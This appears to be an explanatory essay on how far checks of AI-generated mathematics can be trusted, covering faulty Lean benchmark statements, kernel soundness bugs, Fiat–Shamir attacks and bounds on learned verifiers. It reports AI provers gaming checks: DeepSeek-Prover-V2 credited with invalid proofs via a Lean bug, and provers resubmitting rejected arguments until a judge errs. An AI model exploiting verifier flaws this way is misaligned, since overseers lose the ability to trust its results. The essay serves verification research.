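A formal statement can be false because it omits a hypothesis. One competition problem gives 997 points in a plane, marks the midpoint of every pair in red, and asks for a proof that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench omitted the condition that the points are distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also cite a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. That version is more general than the exercise but still true, although they say that the result needs the condition. The exercise asks only for a subspace complementary to another one, and the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that such a subspace exists in every vector space.

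Another CombiBench problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The hypotheses in the Lean version were that N is a period and that no smaller natural number is one. But 0 is smaller than N and always counts as a period, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No word satisfies both hypotheses, so the theorem is vacuously true, and a prover could prove it without doing any combinatorics.

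Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean truncates their subtraction and defines 3 − 5 as 0. One problem in the benchmark FormalMath compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M starts at 2, so M lies strictly inside N. In Lean, b = 1 gives 1 − 4 + 5 = 0 + 5 = 5, and b = 2, 3 and 4 also give 5. N then starts at 5 and lies strictly inside M. The benchmark asks for a proof that M lies strictly inside N, which is false in Lean.

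These faults distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that they had shown to be unprovable and ran two small prover models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the uncorrected statements. After the corrections, one solved three and the other two, so the faulty items had been lowering the scores. In ProofNet, another benchmark, repairing statements that were weaker than the original exercises lowered the pass rates. If a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, its overall score may look reasonable by accident.

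A capable prover also tends to find formal statements that are weaker than intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, settled a problem from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than what Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle produced a trivial proof. The proof was so short that people became suspicious and looked into it. A prover rewarded for every accepted proof would have no incentive to point out the gap.

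Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two language models as checkers of the translations, asking about six types of error for each of 92 problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. Both models were much better at spotting statements with a part missing than statements that mistranslated the original. Newer models probably do better, but a model that compares a statement with its source is a learned verifier, so t has to be measured even if the kernel has an error of zero. Human checking is slow, and benchmark makers ration it. For *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) required all 76 tasks to compile but compared only the riskier statements with their sources by hand.

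### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known argument about faithful translation is over a proof whose main statement was probably translated correctly. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for decades nobody knew whether a smooth flow could develop a point of infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can when a smooth external force acts on the fluid, and published a written paper together with Lean code. Formalizing and checking the argument took a further 17 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. OpenAI says in the code's repository that the Lean theorems are alternatives C and D of the official problem description from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the solution. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled.

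A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) objected in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof is not a translation of the written one, and gave two detailed examples.

In one, the paper needs to solve an equation Nφ = F, where N is differentiation in a fixed slanted direction on a two-dimensional surface. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of φ using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The paper's count can be checked by hand. If F is broken into waves of frequency k, solving the equation can multiply a wave by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. That leaves terms of size 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions their sum is finite because the exponent exceeds 2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative to get terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which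 is a faster decay than it needs. Lean's bound is therefore weaker, but the mismatch gives no reason to doubt the paper's. The theorem is also unaffected, because the kernel accepted the rest of the proof with the weaker bound.

The other example is a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The paper's bound and the Lean bound contain different quantities, and neither clearly implies the other. The paper cites a known theorem about a certain operator, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator, which introduces an extra term. *Thinking Machines* (2025) separates two difficulties of autoformalization that help to explain this: translating what a text says into formal syntax, and reconstructing the steps and background results that it leaves out. An AI that has to reconstruct a cited theorem may well find it easier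 to use a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this should be expected. The AI starts from a formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. This procedure gives the AI no incentive to stay close to the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the right factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. A student who used this result to check their homework would have wrongly concluded that their proof was correct.

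Bastounis and colleagues accept the kernel's verdict and agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that a Lean proof of the theorem is no evidence for the paper's lemmas. Hansen says, "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong", and adds that they are not saying it is correct either (quoted in Reed 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*).

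The kernel is sound only for the claim "this theorem is true", which is in a different language from the claim "this argument is valid". I think most of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish the two claims.

OpenAI's repository describes the code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its paper. That description is accurate if "results" means the main theorems. Bastounis and colleagues take "results" to include the lemmas, and on that reading the description is wrong. Buzzard's question about matching concerns the statement of a theorem, so a Lean proof can pass that test even if it differs from the paper's proof. Hales, writing in the same week as the dispute, lists the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that Lean users have formalized.

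The written proof still matters to anyone who wants to understand the result or reuse its methods. Fabian Circelli told reporters that formalization "is trying to replace peer review". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has checked. He calls this an appeal to authority, because he does not know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

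### Is faithful translation harder than any computable problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they summarize as showing that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem". The proof starts from an imaginary textbook. Its author lists all polynomials with integer coefficients in ten variables, picks one, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

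The remark is trivial if r exists. But the equation may have a solution for every n, in which case r doesn't exist. On their account, a faithful translator must translate the remark when r exists and refuse when it doesn't.

Deciding which case applies is extremely hard. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers can be as hard as the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always do that. A translator with an oracle that solved the halting problem could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It would eventually find an n that worked if one existed, but otherwise it would search for ever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method avoids this. They then build harder versions of the definition, with longer alternations of "there is" and "for every", so that no fixed number of such oracles,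 each stronger than the last, is enough for all of them. "Any computational problem" in their summary means any problem that a computer could solve by taking a finite number of limits, one inside another.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must answer correctly on every text anyone could write. It gives no estimate of how often translators fail on ordinary mathematics. Turing's halting theorem has the same form, and programmers still prove that particular programs stop.

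There is also a way around it that Bastounis and colleagues do not rule out. A translator could write "there is a smallest such n, and with r defined from it the identity holds", which is a well-formed Lean statement whether or not n exists. The translator does not have to decide whether the statement is true, and if it is false no proof will compile. Deciding whether the textbook's remark makes sense is uncomputable, and human readers can't always do that either.

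They give a more useful warning about the usual practice of guessing a translation and checking whether Lean accepts it. They take the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, which has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, and the identity compiles. Truncated subtraction poses the same hazard, because it also returns a default value where a mathematician would say that the expression has no meaning.

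In practice, large translation projects have gone wrong in cruder ways. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into 45,000 Lean declarations. Hales lists this among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who disagree. Jack McCarthy looked at one book in which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and he could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the project had succeeded on exactly the material that was already in mathlib. These forum comments cover only a few of the books, so they don't give an error rate. The project had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly by asking other AI models, but those models missed the errors.

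### Claims with no agreed formal language

Mathematicians can at least settle these arguments by reading the statement, because they agree on what Fermat's Last Theorem means. Many tasks given to language-model judges have no such agreed meaning. Two careful readers can disagree about whether a summary is good, even when they have all the facts. Whether a plan is safe depends on what could go wrong, and nobody has a complete list. For these tasks there is no agreed L, so the condition "for every x outside L" is undefined.

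One response is to narrow the claim until it can be specified. "This is a good summary" becomes "this text has at most 200 words, and every figure in it appears in the source". "This plan is safe" becomes "this plan spends at most £10,000 and changes no files outside one folder". A short program can check these exactly, so the error is zero against every prover. But a summary that leaves out the main finding can still pass, and so can a plan that spends £9,000 on something harmful. Even narrow specifications are hard to get right. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel whose developers revised the specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended.

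The other response is to learn the specification from examples. People label thousands of summaries as good or bad, and a model learns to predict the labels. This can capture qualities that nobody knows how to write down, but the only exact language available is then "texts that this model accepts". A cryptographic proof could establish, with a tiny soundness error, that the model accepted a given summary, but the user would still not know whether the summary was good. In the inequality above, s is close to zero and t is the model's false acceptance rate, measured on particular examples. A prover that can search for texts the model wrongly accepts may push t far above the measured rate.

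Narrowing also leaves a gap that a prover can exploit, but users can find it by reading the specification. They can see that the spending limit doesn't cover harm, and add another condition or have a person review the plan. Users can't find the gaps in a learned specification by reading it, so they discover them from failures.

The better response depends on where the losses would come from. If the worst outcomes are specific, such as overspending or deleted files, a narrow exact check covers them better than a judge that is usually right. Exact checks miss most of what matters when the aim is good writing. A system can also combine the two, with a program enforcing the spending limit and a judge assessing the rest of the plan, but the worst-case bound then covers only the spending.

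## Does a proven guarantee survive its implementation?

A soundness theorem is about an abstract verifier, but the user runs a program. The two can differ if a programmer leaves out a check, if the compiler mistranslates the code, or if the theorem assumes something that no real computer supplies. The inequality for faithful translation therefore needs another term. If b is the probability that the program accepts something the abstract verifier would have rejected, then

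Pr[ program accepts x and q is false ] ≤ s + t + b.

In Lean, s is zero, and a careful reader can keep t small. The size of b depends on who submits the proofs. A bug in a rarely used part of the checker may never affect a mathematician who submits honest proofs, so for her b is close to zero. For a prover that knows about the bug and can trigger it, b is 1.

### A small kernel and a large untrusted system

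The usual way to keep b small is to keep the trusted base small. A Lean user, or an AI, writes a proof mostly in *tactics*, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "try induction". A large program called the *elaborator* turns them into a *proof term*, a complete expression in Lean's logic that records every step. The kernel then checks the term against the rules of the logic. If a buggy tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactic.

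De Moura (2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Someone who wants to submit a bad proof can bypass it, so the kernel has to reject bad terms without its help. Because a proof term is self-contained, other people can write their own kernels to check it again. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, lists several of these kernels in its slides and points out that disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

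The logic that the kernel enforces must also be consistent. Lean's logic was already known to be consistent exactly when a slight extension of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are infinite sizes too large for the standard axioms to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts the extended set theory therefore takes no extra risk by accepting Lean's logic for such statements.

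The trusted base can grow without the user noticing. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and accept the result as true. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the compiler must then be correct too. The security firm Trail of Bits found a low-level text function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. That creates a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows a very short "proof" of the theorem with Lean's usual check marks beside it. The Lean team fixed part of the problem within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days. A reader could have spotted the problem by asking Lean to list the theorem's axioms, which included an extra one for the compiled calculation.

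Other bugs are in the code that proved code depends on. AI agents had written a file-compression library in Lean and proved it correct. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers*, by kirancodes, reported a bug in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof did not cover the runtime.

### Two kernels accept a false proof

A bug disclosed in July 2026 showed that b was not zero for the kernel itself. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, describes the bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect *comparator*, the tool that Lean FRO recommends for proofs from untrusted sources.

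The next bug involved a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar produced with AI assistance and published on 25 July. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians had failed to settle it for nearly a century. The official kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

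On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows, and reported it. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour later. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note, warns that the bug worked even against comparator.

The two kernels had unrelated bugs. The official one omitted a check on part of a complicated kind of definition called a nested inductive type. Nanoda made that check but omitted a different one, and the disproof took advantage of both omissions. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs a week before the Lean report. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence, but, according to de Moura, he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. A third kernel, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because that part of it was a port of the official code. (Copied or correlated errors are also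 a problem when several language models judge the same answer.)

By 1 August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), the notes for the release of 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five fix soundness bugs, two of which could affect users of comparator who did not also run a kernel such as nanoda. De Moura's second postmortem, published on 24 August, covers the hunt for kernel bugs.

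Ordinary proofs were not at risk from the Collatz bug, because Lean's front end catches the bad definition. Only a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel could exploit the bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design invites such bugs. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), posted two days after the fix, he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compares stored proof terms to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that fails to start when your own car breaks down. He also objects that Lean's kernel contains too much. Other systems start from a few axioms and build recursion and complicated definitions outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. He recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have very small kernels, or Candle,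 a verified version of HOL Light.

His point about independent checkers soon became dated, since nanoda caught all of Selsam's bugs, although bug hunters found those bugs and nobody was using them to pass off false proofs as real. His complaint about the size of the kernel has held up better. The Collatz bug and one of the other August soundness bugs were in the code for nested inductive types, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel.

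### Kernels with proofs of their own

Lean's developers responded by adding kernels and proving properties of them. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command to recheck a project with all of them.

| Kernel | Written in | Bug in July 2026 | Proof about the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
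| Official | C++ | Omitted check | None |
| nanoda | Rust | A different omitted check, fixed a week earlier | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Same as the official kernel | Partial |
| con-leche | Lean | Did not exist yet | Proved consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Did not exist yet | Proved to refine con-leche |

Con-leche is *consistent* in the sense that any collection of definitions and theorems it accepts has a model in set theory, an interpretation that makes all the theorems true. No interpretation makes False true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False, whoever wrote it. This rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm as a source of false theorems, including mistakes nobody has thought of. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The consistency proof is machine-checked,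 so users needn't trust Claude. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

The consistency proof is about con-leche's source code, so Lean's compiler or runtime could still introduce an error. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, *refines* the original algorithm, meaning it does only what the original allows. A false proof would probably need matching bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime and in Rust's to get past both kernels.

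According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people used con-leche to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge published in November.

The guarantee still requires some trust in the official kernel, which checked the consistency proof. A bug there could in principle have let a bad proof through. This would matter only if con-leche also had a mistake that the bad proof concealed, and anyone with doubts can check the proof with another kernel. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

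A user also depends on the tools around the kernels. With comparator, a person writes a file containing only the statement to be proved, and an untrusted party supplies the proof. Comparator builds the proof in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to stop malicious code from doing damage. It then checks that the statement has not changed, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that every chosen kernel accepts it. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. It lists what the user must still trust: the logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code, the absence of a bug common to all the kernels, and a person's reading of the statement. Comparator's documentation adds the operating system and the hardware.

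The strongest checks may also be too slow for the largest projects. De Moura reports that people are proposing mathematical libraries of over a billion lines, and that the current way of running extra kernels will not scale to that size.

### A loophole that nobody was looking for

Kumar's disproof exploited two bugs, but a prover doesn't need to know about a bug to benefit from it. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem could sometimes report success when no proof had passed the kernel's normal check, because of a bug in Lean's front end rather than its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this bug led to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, being credited with at least three invalid proofs on two benchmarks.

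The model's developers used *reinforcement learning*, which explains how this can happen without the model intending to cheat or having any concept of a bug. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely in future. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, but one attempt in 10,000 happens to trigger the bug. Only those attempts earn a reward, so training reinforces the behavior that triggers it.

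Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained in this way will exploit any loophole that increases reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, though the mechanism is plausible. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked. The two observations are compatible because Breitner is describing agents that go looking for bugs, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues are describing habits that training reinforces.

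### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash

Interactive proofs can lose their guarantee in another way, even when the code has no mistakes. In sum-check, the verifier draws a random number after each message, so the prover has to repeat the protocol with everyone who wants to check the claim. Most practical systems avoid this with the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover computes these numbers itself by applying a public *hash function*, a program that scrambles its input into random-looking output, to the claim and all previous messages. It then publishes the transcript, and anyone can recompute the hashes and run the usual checks.

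The prover must still choose a message before it can learn the draw, but it can now test messages in private. Consider the false claim of 13 modulo 101, where a dishonest first message survives on at most three of the 101 possible draws. A live verifier would catch most such lies. With Fiat–Shamir, the prover can hash one dishonest cubic, see that the draw is unlucky, and try another. It needs about 34 attempts on average, which a laptop can make instantly. A large prime solves this problem, since with a prime near 2¹²⁸, even 2⁸⁰ attempts would give the prover only about a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of success.

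That calculation treats the hash function as a truly random function, an idealisation called the *random oracle model*. Under the same idealisation, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)* proves that, for a broad class of protocols, a prover that computes Q hashes can increase its chance of cheating by a factor of at most Q + 1.

A real hash function, however, is a short public program, not a random function. Goldwasser and Kalai showed in 2003 that the transformation can fail for this reason, but all the examples known before 2025 were designed to fail. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard argument based on the layer-by-layer circuit protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum. For any choice of hash function, the attack constructs a circuit and a proof of a false statement about the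 circuit's output, and the verifier accepts the proof.

The attack is possible because a system that can prove facts about general computations can also handle a computation that includes the hash function. Such a circuit can compute the verifier's draws itself, which it could never do with real coin tosses. Khovratovich and colleagues also show that for any circuit and any output, they can build another circuit that computes the same function and for which they can "prove" that output, whether or not it is right. Any guarantee would therefore have to depend on how the program is written, not just on which function it computes.

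The theorem about the interactive protocol is still true, but the Fiat–Shamir version replaced the verifier's random coins with hash outputs, which were not an adequate substitute.

Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that idealised models sometimes create confidence in schemes that are "totally insecure in the real world". Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the attack paper exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks. He says there are already dozens of papers on odd cases where Fiat–Shamir fails, and he considers the new case only slightly less contrived. The practical versions of the attack require the attacker to choose the circuit after seeing the hash function, so Schneier's view is reasonable for a company that proves facts about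 its own fixed program but less reassuring for a service that accepts programs from strangers.

Programmers can also get the transformation wrong. In 2022 Trail of Bits described a class of such mistakes, called Frozen Heart, that let malicious users forge proofs in several systems. A typical mistake is to leave some public value out of the hash, so that the prover can choose that value after learning the draw. A reviewer can find this by comparing the code with the published method. That comparison would not reveal the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, which works on code that follows the method exactly.

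### Repairing a kernel and repairing a judge

The Lean kernel had a bug that people could recognize without settling the Collatz conjecture, because it had accepted a term that is invalid under the rules of Lean's logic. Gopinathan could reduce the failure to a few lines, and the fix added the missing check. Anyone can now run old proofs through the new kernel to find out which relied on the bug.

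When a language-model judge accepts a proof with a wrong step, the verdict is mistaken, but no line of code violates its specification, because nobody specified how the judge should read proofs. Its developers can change the prompt or add the example to the training data. They then have to measure the false acceptance rate again, since the change may have helped only with very similar proofs and may have made other verdicts worse.

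A fair objection is that people have trusted kernels for much the same reason they trust judges. Nobody has proved the official Lean kernel correct. For years users relied on it because people had found few soundness bugs and fixed them quickly, so their trust rested on the attacks tried so far. Cryptographers trust their hash functions on similar evidence. Breitner writes that the approach served Lean well until AI models became very good at finding bugs. An estimate of b from that record in June 2026 would have been near zero, but a month later the official kernel accepted Kumar's invalid disproof. Buzzard notes on Xena that some people now think Lean checks don't tell us much at all, though he considers the truth more subtle.

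The objection is right about why people trusted the kernel before October 2026. But the evidence for a kernel improves in a way that the evidence for a judge does not. Developers can add each exploit to a permanent set of tests, and because every term is either valid or invalid under the rules, a correct fix removes one kind of error without adding another. Con-leche's consistency proof excludes a whole class of bugs, including those that future provers might have found. Nobody can prove the corresponding theorem about a judge without first specifying what the judge should accept.

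## What does a learned verifier's measured accuracy guarantee?

People who can't write down exactly which arguments a judge should accept can still label examples. Learning theory can then bound how often a verifier trained on those examples errs on new cases, provided that the new cases come from the same distribution D.

### From a clean record to a bound

The simplest case is a finished judge that nobody will change. Its developers draw m new cases independently from D, and people label them. If the judge errs on at least 1% of D, it gets each case right with probability at most 0.99 and all m right with probability at most 0.99ᵐ, which is just under 1% for m = 460. So if a judge makes no mistakes on 460 cases, either it errs on less than 1% of D or it passed a test it had less than a 1% chance of passing.

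Training makes luck a bigger problem, because it picks the judge from many candidates on the strength of their records. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out the bound for verifiers that read arguments step by step. Let H be the set of candidates, and assume that one of them is perfect. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε has a clean record on m cases with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such candidate has a clean record is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below δ when

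m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Training can then output any candidate that made no errors on the sampled cases, and its error rate will be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2²⁰ candidates (about a million) and ε = δ = 0.01, this takes 100 × (13.9 + 4.6), or about 1,850 cases. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 cases.

Training needs more cases when the formula's assumptions fail. If no candidate is perfect, training can only aim for a verifier nearly as good as the best one, and the paper's proof requires about 383,000 cases to come within one percentage point of it. The number of candidates can also be enormous. A judge with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each is one of 2 to the power of 112 billion possible judges, for which the formula gives nearly 8 trillion cases. Finer measures of complexity than the number of candidates can give smaller figures, but developers usually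 just test the finished judge on new cases, and 460 cases are enough for that.

The proof gets (1 − ε)ᵐ by multiplying a bad verifier's chances of judging each of m cases correctly. This is valid only if every case is a fresh draw from D that does not depend on the verifier. Developers break this condition when they revise a verifier after seeing its mistakes and then test it on the same cases. Provers cause a different problem when they revise an argument after the verifier rejects it. The verifier's error over D is still small, but the revised argument doesn't come from D. If D almost never produces a certain kind of argument, the m cases probably include none, so a verifier that wrongly accepts that kind every time can still make no mistakes on the test.

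### Trying again after a rejection

Suppose a judge accepts each of a prover's false arguments with probability 2%, independently of the others. If the prover keeps submitting new arguments for the same false claim, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is about 51% after 35 tries (1 − 0.98³⁵) and about 87% after 100.

Independence is a simplification, and a real prover may do worse or better. If the judge's 2% comes from a few claims for which it accepts almost anything, then resubmitting doesn't help with the other claims. But a prover can also learn from the verdicts. Suppose a false argument has ten steps, and the judge accepts any given wording of a step with probability 1/5. If the judge returns only a verdict on the whole argument, the prover needs about ten million submissions on average to get all ten steps through. If the judge also identifies the first step it rejects,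 the prover can keep the accepted steps and reword that one, and it needs about 41 submissions. Balcan and colleagues point out that a reasoning model would naturally use a verifier this way, so the verifier's feedback can cause the shift away from D.

If a check has soundness error 2⁻⁴⁰ and uses fresh coins each time, a false claim passes with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰ on each attempt, whatever the prover has learned from earlier ones. These bounds add up, so the probability that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most 1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a billion. The judge's 2% can't be added up this way because it is an average rather than a bound on each attempt.

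### Three goals for a learned verifier

Balcan and colleagues ask what it takes to learn a verifier that withstands such a prover. In their model, an argument is a sequence of steps. The verifier reads each step along with the problem and the earlier steps, and answers yes or no. It accepts the argument if every answer is yes. Otherwise, it marks the first step that gets a no as faulty. They define three goals.

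| | Simple | Trustable | γ-trustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Rarely errs on problems and arguments from D | For most problems from D, accepts all the reference arguments and nothing else | For most problems from D, accepts no faulty argument and at least a share γ of the correct ones |
| Training data | Arguments with the first faulty step marked | Problems with all their correct arguments | Problems with one random correct argument each |
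| Cases for 2²⁰ candidates, ε = δ = 0.01 | About 1,850 | About 1,850 | More than 262,144 in the worst case, for γ = ½ |

The theorem above covers simple verifiers, so their guarantee no longer holds once a prover revises a rejected argument. A trustable verifier's guarantee still holds then because it covers every argument for most problems, and surprisingly, it requires no more training problems than a simple verifier's.

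This is possible because a single problem can test a verifier against every faulty argument for that problem. Suppose a problem has one correct argument of ten steps, with 1,000 possible steps at each point. There are nearly 10³⁰ faulty ten-step arguments, but each must have a first wrong step, and there are only 10 × 999 = 9,990 possible first wrong steps. A verifier that rejects all 9,990 rejects every faulty argument. The (1 − ε)ᵐ calculation then only has to account for the random choice of problems, since the prover in this model chooses the argument but not the problem.

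The model depends on strong assumptions. Each training problem must come with a small, complete set of correct arguments, and the verifier treats any other argument as faulty, even a valid one. The set of possible steps must also be finite and, in practice, small. If a step is any string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible steps, too many to run the verifier on every wrong one.

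When each problem has one correct argument and few possible choices for each step, such a verifier can also be used to solve the problem. Anyone can try possible first steps until the verifier accepts one, then do the same for the second step, and so on. Learning to check arguments is then about as hard as learning to solve the problems.

Many problems have too many correct arguments to list, so a γ-trustable verifier is learned from one random correct argument per problem and no faulty ones. The proposed learner keeps every candidate that accepts all the training arguments, and accepts a new argument only if all of those candidates do. If one candidate is perfect, it is always among those kept, so the learner never accepts a faulty argument for any problem, including problems that D would never produce. This worst-case guarantee depends entirely on that assumption, and nobody has shown that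 any language model is a perfect verifier.

This learner may also reject far too much. Suppose there is only one problem and its possible arguments fall into 2²⁰ equal blocks. All the blocks are correct except one, and each candidate verifier rejects a different block. Seeing a correct argument shows only that its block is correct. Balcan and colleagues prove that with 262,144 training arguments, any learner that accepts at least half of the correct arguments has at least a one in three chance of accepting faulty ones. A learner that accepts only the blocks it has seen needs about 727,000 arguments to cover half of them.

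The number of candidates alone doesn't make the task hard. Suppose instead that there are 20 possible axioms and the learner doesn't know which ones are legitimate. There are again 2²⁰ candidates, one for each set of axioms, but here the learner can list the axioms it has seen in correct proofs and reject any proof that uses another. The number of examples it needs is proportional to 20, not 2²⁰, because one correct proof can show that several axioms are legitimate, which rules out many candidates.

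### Verifiers that face any sequence of inputs

In the trustable model, problems still come from the distribution D. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops this condition too. Its verifier faces an arbitrary sequence of problems and arguments, which may depend on everything it has done so far. For each argument, it either names the first faulty step or accepts the whole argument, and then an expert reveals the correct verdict. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes, however long the sequence is.

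If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier's best strategy is to judge each step by a majority vote of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so with 2²⁰ candidates, one of them perfect, the verifier makes at most 20 mistakes, even against a prover that tries to cause as many as possible.

A verifier that must never accept a bad step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, even if the majority accept it. A wrong rejection may eliminate only one candidate. In the worst case the verifier makes 1,048,575 mistakes, for instance when exactly one of 2²⁰ arguments is bad and each candidate rejects a different one. But if the verifier may accept one bad argument in that example, it can accept everything until the expert identifies the bad one, and it makes only one mistake in total.

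Between these extremes, Balcan and colleagues calculate the best possible trade-off between accepted bad steps and total mistakes for any class of verifiers. For every class of 2²⁰ verifiers, their upper bound on total mistakes is 1,048,575 if the verifier may accept no bad steps, 1,447 if it may accept one, and 184 if it may accept two. Some infinite classes have no finite limit on mistakes unless the verifier may accept at least a certain number of bad steps.

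A mistake bound does not limit the harm from any particular mistake. A prover that can cause only one false acceptance can still try to save it for the claim where it matters most. While learning, the verifier also needs the expert's answer for the arguments it accepts, so it saves the expert no work.

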